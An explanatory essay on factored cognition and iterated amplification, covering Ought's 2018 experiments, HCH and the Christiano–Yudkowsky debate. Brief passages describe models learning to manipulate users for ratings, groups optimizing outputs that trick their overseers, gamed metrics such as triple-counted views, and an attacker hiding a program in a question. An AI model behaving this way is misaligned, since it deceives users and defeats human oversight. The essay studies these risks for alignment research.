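# How far hard cognitive tasks can be split into small pieces

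## What it means to split cognitive work, and why anyone wants to

Factored cognition means doing a complex piece of thinking by breaking it into many small, mostly independent subtasks and giving each to a different person. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a series of experiments on it in 2018. Whether hard problems can be split this way matters to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, because some plans for training and supervising powerful systems only work if they can. Paul Christiano, who devised the best known of these plans, and his critic Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in 2018 about whether hard problems can be split this way.

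*Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of deciding how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. A person working alone would read for some weeks, form impressions, change her mind and decide. The table shows part of one way to split the job, with subquestions that are only illustrative.

| Position | What the worker sees | What the worker sends back |
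|---|---|---|
| Top | The $100,000 question and, later, the answers to her own subquestions | A recommendation |
| One level down | "Which ways of preventing childhood deaths have good evidence on cost per death averted?" | A short ranked list, with reasons |
| Two levels down | "By what percentage did deaths fall in the villages that received bed nets, according to this trial report?" | One number and a page reference |

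The person reading the trial report can do her job without knowing that anyone has $100,000 to spend. She is a worker, meaning whoever does one piece of a task, whether a person or a copy of an AI model. Her context is everything she can see or remember while working, which here is one question and one report. If she must also stop after a fixed short time and remembers nothing afterwards, she is a short-lived worker. Her subtask is self-contained because she can solve it without knowing the larger task it belongs to. "Is the second option too risky?" would not be self-contained, because she would need to know what the options are, whose money is at stake and how much of it they can afford to lose.

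Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the text of a talk, describes the arrangement in more detail. Each worker gets a workspace with one question in it and can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions, each of which goes to a different person. A budget limits how large the tree of questions can grow. Some material is too big to fit into a question. For example, a worker asking why a novel's protagonist crashed the car can't paste in the whole novel. Workers can instead pass each other pointers, which are references that the recipient opens only as far as necessary.

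Workers can also form a line instead of a tree, each picking up where the last one stopped. The result then depends on the hand-over note, the limited message that each worker leaves for the next. Ought tried this too, with programmers who each had ten minutes. The same arrangements can be used with language models, where the context is the text the model is given. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* describes one method in which the model answers each subquestion in a new context, so that stray hints in the original question cannot influence the answer.

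### Why the workers are short-lived

People split work into fifteen-minute pieces because of how developers train AI models. Splitting it this way seems counterproductive if the aim is just to get an answer.

A developer who wants a model to do a task well has to show it examples of good work or score its attempts. The rules of Go supply a score, but most tasks that matter don't come with one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could copy human judgments about the designs, but those may be far from the best possible. It could learn from how real transit systems turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. The developer could instead score a stand-in, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a model trained hard enough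 on that score may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Imitation is safer because a model that copies what a careful person does in each small situation stays within the range of known human behaviour. According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's plan, imitation considerably reduces the risk of a misaligned model but doesn't eliminate it, and it severely limits what the model can do.

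Imitation also requires many examples, and people can produce short ones faster. A hundred people working eight-hour days produce 4,800 ten-minute samples or a hundred one-day samples per day, but only a hundred ten-year samples per decade. Short samples also leave less out of the record. Over years of work, a person builds up hunches and half-remembered facts that are never written down, so a model trained on the record would copy decisions without access to their causes. Ought argued that a limit of about fifteen minutes per workspace prevents such unrecorded knowledge from building up, because workers can pass information to each other only through written questions and answers.

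A model that imitates fifteen minutes of work can do, at best, what fifteen minutes allows. Ought's project page, also titled *Factored Cognition*, gives the example of a newcomer to physics who has to explain a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Fifteen minutes is too short to learn what the words mean, but she could delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of herself, each of whom also experiences fifteen minutes of working time. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the group comes to 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a working year, though no one works for longer than fifteen minutes.

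### Amplification and distillation

Hiring ten thousand people for every question is impractical, so Christiano's plan alternates two operations. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. In distillation, the developer trains a new model to reproduce the group's answers without help. The new model then replaces the old one as the person's assistant, and the cycle repeats.

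Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. Given a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and X answers with A₁. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and then H writes the final answer A. Since people's time is expensive, a second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the results. H′ and X can then together produce many question-and-answer pairs for X to train on.

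At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions unaided. X learns to copy those answers. H can then handle slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, and X learns to copy those results too. This repeats with harder and harder questions, and at each step X learns to match a group that is modestly better than X alone. Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by searching ahead with its own move-predictor and then training the predictor to guess what the search would choose. In Go, the search procedure and the definition of winning come from the game, but in Christiano's scheme a person has to supply both by choosing the subquestions and deciding how to weigh the answers.

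In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five toy problems. In one, the model must use a rule for shuffling 64 items to find where a given item lands after many shuffles. If σ is one shuffle, the question can be split using the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). The position of x after 2k shuffles can be found by first finding its position after k, then finding where an item starting from that spot would be after k more. The model learned all five problems almost as fast as one that trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training took tens of millions of worked examples. But the demonstrations came from a hand-written program rather than a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

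After training, the tree of subquestions is gone, leaving an ordinary model that may solve the problem as a whole and in a quite different way. This puzzled a reader who commented on Ought's talk. If the model is trained only on top-level questions and answers, the reader asked, why not collect them from a few experts thinking in the normal way, which would certainly be cheaper? This seems right for questions the experts can answer. As the reader acknowledged, the tree is useful for questions that are too hard for them, where nobody has a good answer for the model to copy and the only way to get one is to build it from answers to easier questions.

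### HCH, the imagined tree

The ideal behind the training loop is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Paul Christiano (2018) describes it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in 2016. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be, while granting that it had plenty of problems.

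The consultation has to stop somewhere. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the tower is infinite and nobody does any work. A commenter on the post suggested the natural fix, which is that each Hugh answers if he can and otherwise splits the question into simpler ones and passes those down. Christiano agreed that without some guarantee like this, the definition does not pick out a single system.

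Trees of this kind grow very fast. If each person asks two subquestions, there is one worker at the top, then two, four, eight, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 on the twentieth level below. The whole tree holds 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 people. Nobody assembles them in the training loop. Each round of amplification adds one level and uses one person with two copies of the latest model, each copy standing in for everything beneath it. Twenty rounds would reach the depth of the two-million-person tree if distillation lost nothing. Ought doubted that this was achievable. It thought lossless distillation in rich domains would require far better machine learning than existed in 2018, and would probably be impossible in some domains.

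When asked what such a tree could do with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and a day of thought each, Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers could use pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic. That tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thinking, so the amount of thinking is not the obstacle. The questioner replied that one day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do all day.

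### Three meanings of "can be split"

Arguments about factored cognition go wrong easily because the phrase "this task can be split" covers three different claims.

One claim is about mechanical steps. A computer program consists of operations so simple that a roomful of clerks could carry them out with pencil and paper, each following a rule without knowing what the program is for. So any computation can be cut into trivial pieces. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports a check that this holds for its question-and-answer format. The engineer Derek Elkins used only questions and answers to build an interpreter for the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which one can write any program. Once he had worked through two small expressions by hand, the software could evaluate every later expression by reusing the recorded steps. The claim is true, but it settles little, because the clerks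 can run a program that solves the problem only if somebody has found one. For Ought, the difficult question was whether short-lived workers can come up with that program between them.

A stronger claim is that a task can be split so that some worker understands each part and some worker understands how the parts fit together. The safety argument depends on this claim. Ought hoped that any bad outcome would have to result from a chain of reasoning steps that people had endorsed, and a clerk who copies symbols for a program nobody understands hasn't endorsed any of its reasoning. Ought's later *Factored Cognition* primer (2022) makes the same distinction between systems whose individual reasoning steps people supervise and systems that people judge only by their final results.

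The remaining claim concerns how much extra work splitting creates. A task might divide into intelligible pieces but take so much more work that way that nobody would bother. Developers who split the work would then lose out to those who did not, and any safety gained from splitting would be lost too. Ought's early trials give some idea of the overhead. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar places. They mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split, roughly twelve times as long. This was partly due to inexperience and partly to the frantic pace caused by the 90-second limit. Ought came to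 prefer limiting how much each worker could read and write, for instance to 400 characters, rather than limiting the time. Its update on the trials concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but warned that they had probably not reached its central difficulties.

A twelvefold overhead is less of a problem if it applies only during training than if it applies every time someone wants an answer. In amplification and distillation, the work is split during training, and the finished model then answers alone at a model's ordinary speed. Christiano and colleagues point out that the subanswers only have to help "at all" for the training signal to be useful: ten copies that together do 10% better than one copy still give that copy something to learn from. Cotra leaves open whether the training itself would be practical.

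Ought's factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into pieces that are small, self-contained, meaningful to the worker who gets them and easier than the original task. Ought set two standards for it. The lower is that workers who each work only briefly can together match what one person can do over a long time, on essentially all important tasks. The higher is that, with a large enough budget, they outperform every other systematic way of solving problems.

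Everyone in this debate accepts that clerks could run a program by hand. They disagree about understanding and about how much work is needed, and Ought itself named a case that challenges the claims on both points, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Someone who has read that far has solved dozens of easier exercises and picked up concepts and habits that help with the new problem. A worker with fifteen minutes has none of this background, so the group would have to write it down in a form that strangers could use. Ought's speaker admitted that it was not entirely clear how to do this.

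## The case that most cognitive work can be split

A worker who has only fifteen minutes lacks the weeks of practice that a reader halfway through a mathematics textbook has had. Christiano thinks large groups of such workers can still reach good answers, though perhaps slowly. In 2018 Yudkowsky challenged him to explain how workers who each have only a day could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano accepted that amplification can never do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he expected people with only a short time each to "eventually converge to good enough answers". He proposed that he and Yudkowsky look for simple tasks on which their intuitions differed, and then run the experiment.

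He was willing to accept slowness only during training. He thought a finished system that ran even ten times slower than its competitors would almost certainly lose.

The standard for "good enough" is also lower than it may seem. Christiano endorsed Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* as a reasonable account of his views. According to Zhu, the plan aims to give users something like the help of 1,000 competent people working together for ten years, in far less time and at much lower cost, rather than an assistant that could make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. Each cycle of training only has to leave the assistant a little more capable than before. Zhu describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back. Christiano and colleagues add that the copies don't have to work at the same time. Many tasks are hard to share among people because one step has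 to wait for another, but a copy can start when the previous one has finished.

Someone still has to find a good way to split the problem. Ought proposes that the workers treat this as one more question. The worker at the top first asks "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then asks someone else to carry out that approach, so she may never need her own insight into the problem. If the budget grows, she can use more of it on the first question, or ask how to look for approaches.

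### Ordinary thinking already works in pieces

Splitting looks less strange next to the way people handle long projects. Someone who spends three years writing a book doesn't have three years of thinking in her head on any given morning. She has forgotten most of what she read, and she starts from an outline, a draft and some notes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* includes a bare version of this arrangement under the name "iteration". Each worker receives the problem, the number of turns left and the previous worker's partial answer. With three turns, the formula is

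f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where x is the problem, H is one fifteen-minute worker and "init" is a blank first answer. The innermost worker goes first. Ought considered this much more powerful than a single worker, as long as people can write and read the notes in the time they have. The likeness to the author is imperfect, though. She wrote her notes herself and still has the skills she had when she wrote them, while a new worker has only the page.

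Rafael Harth, who studied factored cognition independently, took the comparison with ordinary thinking further. He concluded that anyone who thinks about something for a while is producing subproblems, and that understanding a problem is itself a kind of factored cognition. He observed that the mind does some things in a single step, without our being able to see how, but many people can't multiply 12 by 17 that way. They think of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and then 170 + 34. Similarly, if you can't immediately think of a good present for a friend, you ask yourself what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately.

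If that is right, a tree of workers does nothing that human thought doesn't already do, and the optimists have a good reason to expect it to accomplish a lot. But Harth himself came to doubt HCH. He asked how a worker who has one hour at the top of a tree differs from a single person who thinks for a hundred years, and found two differences.

One difference between the worker in the tree and the lone thinker is how often they can switch between asking and answering. People who understand a problem better ask better questions about it, so Harth supposed that each answer adds a fixed fraction c of the progress made so far. After t questions, progress has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. The worker gets excellent answers but has time for only a few questions. The lone thinker can ask millions, though she may get only a thousandth as much from each, which makes her factor (1 + c/1000)ᵗ. If c is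 one half and the worker has time for 20 questions, the worker's progress grows about 3,300-fold. The lone thinker overtakes that after roughly 16,000 questions. At five seconds each, those take less than 24 hours of the century she has.

Harth's model is crude, as he says, but it exposes a weakness in Ought's answer about finding approaches. If good questions depend on earlier answers, then coming up with the right questions at the start is about as hard as solving the problem.

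The other difference is that workers in a tree have to put every insight into words for the next person. Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show a group solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, if the participants did not know the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about these methods, didn't expect a small group to manage this either, at least without extra tricks. But he disagreed about very large trees, arguing that with a billion workers or more, the reasoning need not look like anything one person does, and methods closer to brute force become feasible. Harth had ruled out brute force from the start. It might well find answers, but the appeal of splitting was that people could follow and endorse the reasoning, and searching through enormous numbers of possible approaches makes that harder.

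### Workers who can keep talking

The rules of the original tree cause some of the loss between workers, because each exchange ends after one question and one answer. Ought points out that a group limited to plain messages cannot sort a list of a million items, because nobody can get the list to the first worker. Christiano's later version, strong HCH, lets workers pass pointers and hold conversations.

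A worker who wants to know 300 × 5019 can replace each number with a label and ask someone else, "What is #1 times #2?" The recipient can look up what #1 stands for, or pass the label on to another person without looking it up. This is pointless for a small number, but the same method works for a whole book or the million-item list.

Workers can also hold pointers to each other. Suppose @1 stands for a new worker who hasn't read anything yet. When another worker sends her a question, the asker gets back an answer and a second pointer, @2, which stands for the new worker as she is after that exchange. A follow-up to @2 returns @3. All of these pointers stay available, so the asker can go back to @1 and put a different question to someone who has never heard the first. The asker can also include @2 in a message to a third worker, who can then consult @2.

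Strong HCH fixes the problem of missing context fairly well. Under the old rules, whoever wrote a subquestion had to guess what the recipient would need to know. Now the recipient can ask which units to use, or go to the worker who studied the relevant chapter. Harth agreed that this helps but thought the other difficulties he had raised remained. Each worker still has little time, and what she learns from others still reaches her as text.

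Human workers pose a further difficulty because nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume from it more than once. Ought works around this by saving the written workspace and giving it to a different person, hoping it contains enough to put her in roughly the same frame of mind. This is less of a problem for language models, because a developer can save a model's context and reload it exactly.

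Ought also considered a command that would turn the whole tree of workspaces into an object that workers could examine through pointers. Workers might then catch failures that don't come from any single worker's mistake. But Ought acknowledged a bootstrapping problem, because reasoning about a huge tree when each worker sees only a small part of it is probably hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

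### Would the tree be a bureaucracy?

In HCH, people refer questions to colleagues and wait for replies, much as they would in an office. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called it "The Infinite Bureaucracy" in 2022 and argued that anyone who has worked at a real company should expect it to fail. Christiano and colleagues had earlier drawn the opposite lesson from organisations, which often do far better than individuals despite office politics and conflicting preferences.

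In reply to a similar point, Wentworth said that a hundred people naturally get more done in a month than one person, because they work a hundred times the hours. Factored cognition depends on whether they can do so without any one of them doing a very large share of the work. He also thought it didn't help that many problems can be split, because a plan to solve alignment this way could fail on a single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial.

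Shah answered Wentworth with several reasons why a tree of AI workers would differ from a human bureaucracy. He said that people in a typical bureaucracy don't seem to pursue the goals it exists to serve. The workers he has in mind are AI systems that have learned to do a task about as well as a person and, if training goes well, don't have people's other desires. Shah thinks getting such workers is the hard part. Even if they did have human desires, he expected less politics among identical copies. He also thought they would escape some of the rules that the outside world forces on large organisations and that small teams can often ignore.

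He next argues that teaching a careful way of working to a thousand employees costs about a thousand times as much as teaching it to one. With copies of a single model, a designer pays once and every copy follows the same protocol, so the protocol can be far more elaborate for the same money. Wentworth accepted this and added that if so much depends on the protocol, it should be at the centre of proposals like HCH, and testing it on people should be a high priority.

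Shah's remaining reason is the number of workers. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. He thought the approximation would probably be poor, but that a group that large would have strategies no human organisation has. In an earlier discussion he guessed that imperfect distillation might multiply the number of rounds by a hundred, which still seemed reasonable to him.

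Wentworth objected that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any failing idea by supposing that the trend reverses at some enormous size. Shah partly agreed, conceding that size helps only if a small group of fifteen-minute workers does at least slightly better than one of them, a medium group does better than a small one, and so on. The reasons to expect this have to come from something other than size, mainly the shared goal and the common protocol. The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ therefore adds nothing for someone who doubts that those are enough.

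Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH on other grounds, thought that Wentworth was too quick to generalise from human institutions. Economists have theories about why large firms exist when people could instead sell their services on an open market, and about where markets waste resources. According to Dai, these theories all assume that the participants have different interests. Without that assumption, the models would show little or no waste, and it would be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist. Real companies would then be weak evidence about copies that share a goal. Dai asked why a common goal and an unlimited supply of free labour would still not be enough.

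Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same literature. He thinks a major limit on organisations is the difficulty of assigning credit, which means working out whose contribution made the result better or worse. This is hard even when everyone wants the same thing. For example, people with a single shared goal would still find prices useful, because prices would show them what something costs someone else. He had worked at startups of about twenty people who were mostly working toward the same goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

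Another participant in the discussion supported him with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. Then they agreed that each person could do as they liked, provided they estimated the resulting infection risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance. Even though they trusted each other to report honestly, the payments saved them a great deal of negotiation.

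Dai agreed that prices carry information, but replied that laborious work need not be a serious problem when labour is free. Free labour helps only if it can produce the missing information. A worker who receives ten conflicting answers has fifteen minutes to decide which to trust. She can ask others to judge the answers, but then she has to decide how far to trust the judges.

Wentworth also argued that a tree can go wrong even when everyone in it means well. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives a gripping argument for it. If the argument is persuasive enough, each worker passes it to the one above. In a very large tree this will happen many times, and the messages that reach the top will be the ones people find hardest not to pass on, whether or not they are true. *Paul's research agenda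 FAQ* acknowledges a related danger. In Zhu's example, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, one group of workers proposes increasing views, and another group does this by counting every view three times. Shah granted that selection effects like the one Wentworth described might be a major problem, but he didn't think there was good real-world evidence that they are enough to make teams useless.

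Both men eventually imagined a tree made of copies of themselves. Shah felt many Shahs would do much better than one if they had time to get used to a protocol. Wentworth expected a small team of Wentworths to do far better than he would alone, but thought most of them would refuse to work in anything like HCH. He was wary of his optimism about the small team because most people probably believe copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

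### The 2018 experiment

None of this shows that the training loop works at all. The early evidence on that comes from the experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a hand-written program stood in for the person. Besides the shuffling problem, the model had to work out the value of one variable from 64 definitions, find which tree in a forest a point belongs to, measure the shortest route through a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and sum a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern.

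The last of these shows how easily such problems can be split. The pattern 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit, matches 16 strings. The program fills in the first star with 0 and then with 1, asks the model for the two smaller sums, each over eight strings, and adds them. It splits each smaller sum the same way until no stars are left and it can look up the value.

Finding a route splits less cleanly, because a subquestion can be as hard as the original question. To find the first step from x to y, the program queries the model with that same question. It gets a second candidate by querying again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It then checks that both candidates are neighbours of x, uses the model to estimate how far each is from y, and keeps the nearer one. Early in training, the model's suggestions are useless, so the program relies on random neighbours. Repeatedly keeping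 the better of two candidates is enough to improve the answers.

The problems started at size 8 and grew in steps towards 64, increasing whenever the model matched at least 85% of the answers it was learning from. The model learned all five tasks, using about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers. This is evidence that a model can learn steadily from a target that keeps changing, with no outside score to correct it, which had not been obvious.

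The experiment is weaker evidence that thinking can be split, because the program processed the network one link at a time while the model it trained took in all 128 links at once. Christiano and colleagues counted the model's access to the whole network as an advantage, since solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Even on these five tasks, running the program's splits directly would have been inefficient.

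Wentworth complained in 2022 that an introductory AI safety course taught the subject with two papers that got acceptable results by choosing tasks that were easy to split and writing the splits by hand. This is a fair description of the 2018 experiment, whose designers wrote out a way to divide each problem before training began. The experiment therefore did not test whether short-lived workers can find a workable way to divide a hard problem, which sceptics think they cannot do.

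EleutherAI, an open research group, later tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Working step by step from the inside out, instead of answering at once, raised its accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest expressions and from 2% to 17% on the most deeply nested ones. Splitting did not help with five-option word problems, where guessing gives 20%. GPT-3 scored 22% without worked examples, 21% with them, and 22% when it went through the solution in two steps, though later models solve such problems easily. Brackets show where to split an arithmetic expression, but in a word problem the solver has to work out which calculations to do, and EleutherAI suspected that the worked examples had left out that step.

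## The case that hard work needs one mind that understands it

Yudkowsky thinks some ideas take longer to understand than a short-lived worker has, and that adding workers does not solve this. He wrote up his objections to Christiano's plan in March 2018, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, published them with Christiano's replies as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*.

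Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name something such a system could not do, and Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, often millions of numbers, a little at a time to reduce its errors. The simplest method moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Hessian-free optimization also takes account of how quickly the slope changes in each direction, so it can take long steps where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes quickly. It does this without writing out the full table of these rates of change, called the Hessian. For a network with a million parameters, the table would have a trillion entries. According to *Block-Diagonal Hessian-Free Optimization* (2017), inverting the whole table is infeasible for most deep networks.

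Yudkowsky granted that Hessian-free optimization was a slightly dated example, because nobody still used it. He chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. A teacher can explain a second derivative by comparing it to acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. Even if a good one exists, he added, a person who doesn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

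### The argument and the replies

Yudkowsky's workers are clever but have learned little mathematics. The table sets the steps of his argument beside Christiano's replies.

| Step | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each worker starts with arithmetic, reaches algebra by the end of her day, and then stops. | Even people with only a short time will eventually reach good enough answers. |
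| 2 | Nobody can invent Hessian-free optimization without understanding calculus, so no worker can do it. | Such groups can probably do things that look even harder. Experiments on simpler tasks should settle it. |
| 3 | If the group produces the method anyway, its members are carrying out a program whose purpose they cannot judge. | Well-meaning workers could indeed carry out a harmful program. Whether a group can become capable without one is a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work". |
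| 4 | A worker's good intentions affect only what she understands, so they need not carry over to the whole. | The safety argument doesn't assume that they do. It depends on starting with workers who do no harmful optimization and combining them without adding any. |

In Christiano's replies, optimization means searching for whatever scores best on some measure. It becomes harmful when the measure differs from what people want. For example, the workers might collectively search for outputs that make them report high approval, without realising it. Yudkowsky expected a strong search of this kind to find outputs that trick them. Christiano agreed that if the group did something like this, they would face their original problem again.

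Yudkowsky called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. His replies read like those of a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, and that this leaves the man powerless. If the replies include a restaurant order, he can't ask for the dish he likes, because he doesn't know that he is ordering.

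The bureaucracy comes from an earlier conversation, in which Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody having an overall picture. Yudkowsky says Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate. The phone numbers are like the pointers to workers in strong HCH. A pointer can lead a worker to someone who knows a fact she needs, but neither may know what the fact is for. Letting the workers break the rules when something seems wrong doesn't help much, because they can't tell whether the group is using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil.

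Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that a group of good people can be harmful as a whole, and that a safety argument needs some further assumption. Christiano assumes that a group can become more capable without harmful optimization. To check this, he would have a more capable overseer, with some access to each new model's internal workings, look for actions the model chose for their bad side effects. He considered this a hard problem. The check also depends on amplification, since the overseer gets its greater ability from the group. If no worker understands a method, it isn't clear how the group would recognise the method as harmful.

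Eric Langlois made this worry more precise in the comments on Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about workers who each see only a small input and pass everything else along as pointers. Small inputs make any one worker harder to manipulate, but a group that can answer general questions can probably also run any program, including one that an attacker has hidden in the question. Langlois compared this to a software attack that makes a program run fragments of its own code in a new order, without adding any code. William Saunders added that limiting what each worker sees may also make it harder for the group to notice the attack.

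The claim that a day is too short depends on what the worker knows at the start of it. Yudkowsky specified someone who knows only arithmetic, but a copy of a present-day language model starts with calculus learned from its training text. The challenge now has to concern ideas that no worker learned in training and that take longer to grasp than the worker has. Yudkowsky was less worried about workers with more time, and thought that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. But the training plan ruled out such workers because it needs many short examples.

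Christiano's expectation that people will converge on good enough answers also needs support, and Yudkowsky used the game of Go to explain why. In his example, a network chooses slightly better moves the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds, runs it for another 200, and trains a third to copy the result. If the original network stops improving, this process will too, because it includes no outside score to learn from. AlphaGo had such a score, but amplification relies only on the workers' own judgment.

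The disagreement was still unresolved after GPT-3 appeared. One critic argued that language models had made Yudkowsky's doubts about imitating people look much worse than they had in 2018. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that they probably still disagreed about whether many harmless reasoners could divide the work of understanding certain mathematics problems well enough to have insights about them. The defender doubted it, but had seen little evidence either way.

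### Must the understanding be in one worker?

Yudkowsky considers two possibilities, that one worker understands the method or that nobody does. He leaves out a third, in which several workers each understand a part and another knows roughly how the parts fit together. His own example is a fair test of this third possibility.

*Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) applied the method to deep neural networks, but most of the method's parts were older. Researchers had studied the basic technique for decades. In 1994 Pearlmutter published an efficient way to calculate the curvatures it uses, and Schraudolph extended this in 2002.

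The method combines two simple ideas. One is that comparing two slopes gives the effect of the Hessian, H, along a single direction d:

Hd ≈ (∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)) / ε

Here θ is the list of parameters, f is the error, ∇f is its slope and ε is a tiny number. The other idea is to use conjugate gradient, an existing procedure that can find a good step from values of Hd alone. Someone who writes this procedure needs to know only that she can send out a direction d and get back Hd, not that H describes a neural network. This agreement is an interface, meaning the limited set of facts that the makers of two parts need to know about each other's part.

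The interface leaves out a requirement on the training data. When Martens tried existing versions of the method on neural networks, they failed or were far too slow to be practical, so he had to make several changes. One was to keep the same sample of data for a whole run and change it only afterwards. Conjugate gradient chooses each direction so that it doesn't interfere with the earlier ones, which works only if H stays the same throughout a run, and a new sample changes H. A worker in charge of the data might reasonably draw a new small sample for each slope, as developers often do to save time. The method would then fail even though both workers had done their jobs sensibly.

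A different problem arose because the curvatures were so accurate. Conjugate gradient could find directions in which the error barely curved, and then move very far along them, past the region where its approximation of the error was accurate. Martens therefore compared the actual improvement after each step with the predicted improvement. If the ratio of actual to predicted was below 1/4, he multiplied a number that controlled caution by 3/2, and if it was above 3/4, he multiplied that number by 2/3. Anyone who can do arithmetic could apply this rule, but finding a rule that worked required someone who understood both the procedure and the limits of the approximation.

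This history counts against the strictest version of the claim that one mind has to understand everything, because different people worked out different parts and passed them on in writing. But they all had far more than a day's mathematical training, and Martens alone wrote the paper that got the parts to work together on deep networks. The history is consistent with a weaker claim, that somebody has to understand several parts at once for long enough to see why they don't work together. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds only if this takes more than a day for at least some important tasks.

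Some understanding may be hard to split because nobody can describe how it comes about. Another commenter on *Prize for probable problems* asked whether amplification could reproduce insights that come suddenly after hours or years of thinking about a problem. People aren't conscious of the mental search that presumably produces these insights, so it is unclear which subquestions they should ask.

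*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* begins with a famous example. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the problem is to find n and x. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator) that solved the problem for streets of every length. He said it was simple, and that as soon as he heard the problem he knew what form the answer would take.

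The puzzle is easy to split if you only want the two numbers. The totals match when x² = n(n + 1)/2, so about 450 workers could each take one value of n and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The worker with n = 288 would find x = 204. Ramanujan found more than this, but the group could get further by also trying shorter streets, which would give solutions at n = 1, 8, 49 and 288. Someone looking at this list might notice that 288 = 6 × 49 − 8 + 2, and that 49 = 6 × 8 − 1 + 2. The same rule correctly gives 1,681 next. So even when a person can't explain an insight, others may be able to reach much of the same result in steps. But one worker still has to see the whole list to notice the pattern, and in a harder problem perhaps nobody would know what list to make.

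### Wentworth's case from ordinary work

Wentworth argued from his experience of companies. He called his 2022 post an uncharitable rant and warned that it gave his intuitions rather than his considered views, which were usually kinder. The post draws on two of his earlier essays, which make the argument more calmly.

His main claim is that good interfaces are scarce. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* begins with a fridge whose owner, the design writer Don Norman, couldn't set the temperature correctly. The fridge seemed to have one control for the freezer and another for the fresh food, but it had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control affected both. A group can likewise split a question into parts that seem separate but affect each other. The workers on those parts will then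 keep undoing each other's work, as would two people who each tried to set the temperature of one compartment.

Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it was. They argued for about half an hour. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, so adding something at the top moved nothing else. The engineer's built them from the top down, so the same change moved everything. At least they knew they had misunderstood each other. If the designer had sent a written request and the engineer had carried it out, neither would have known until the page came back wrong.

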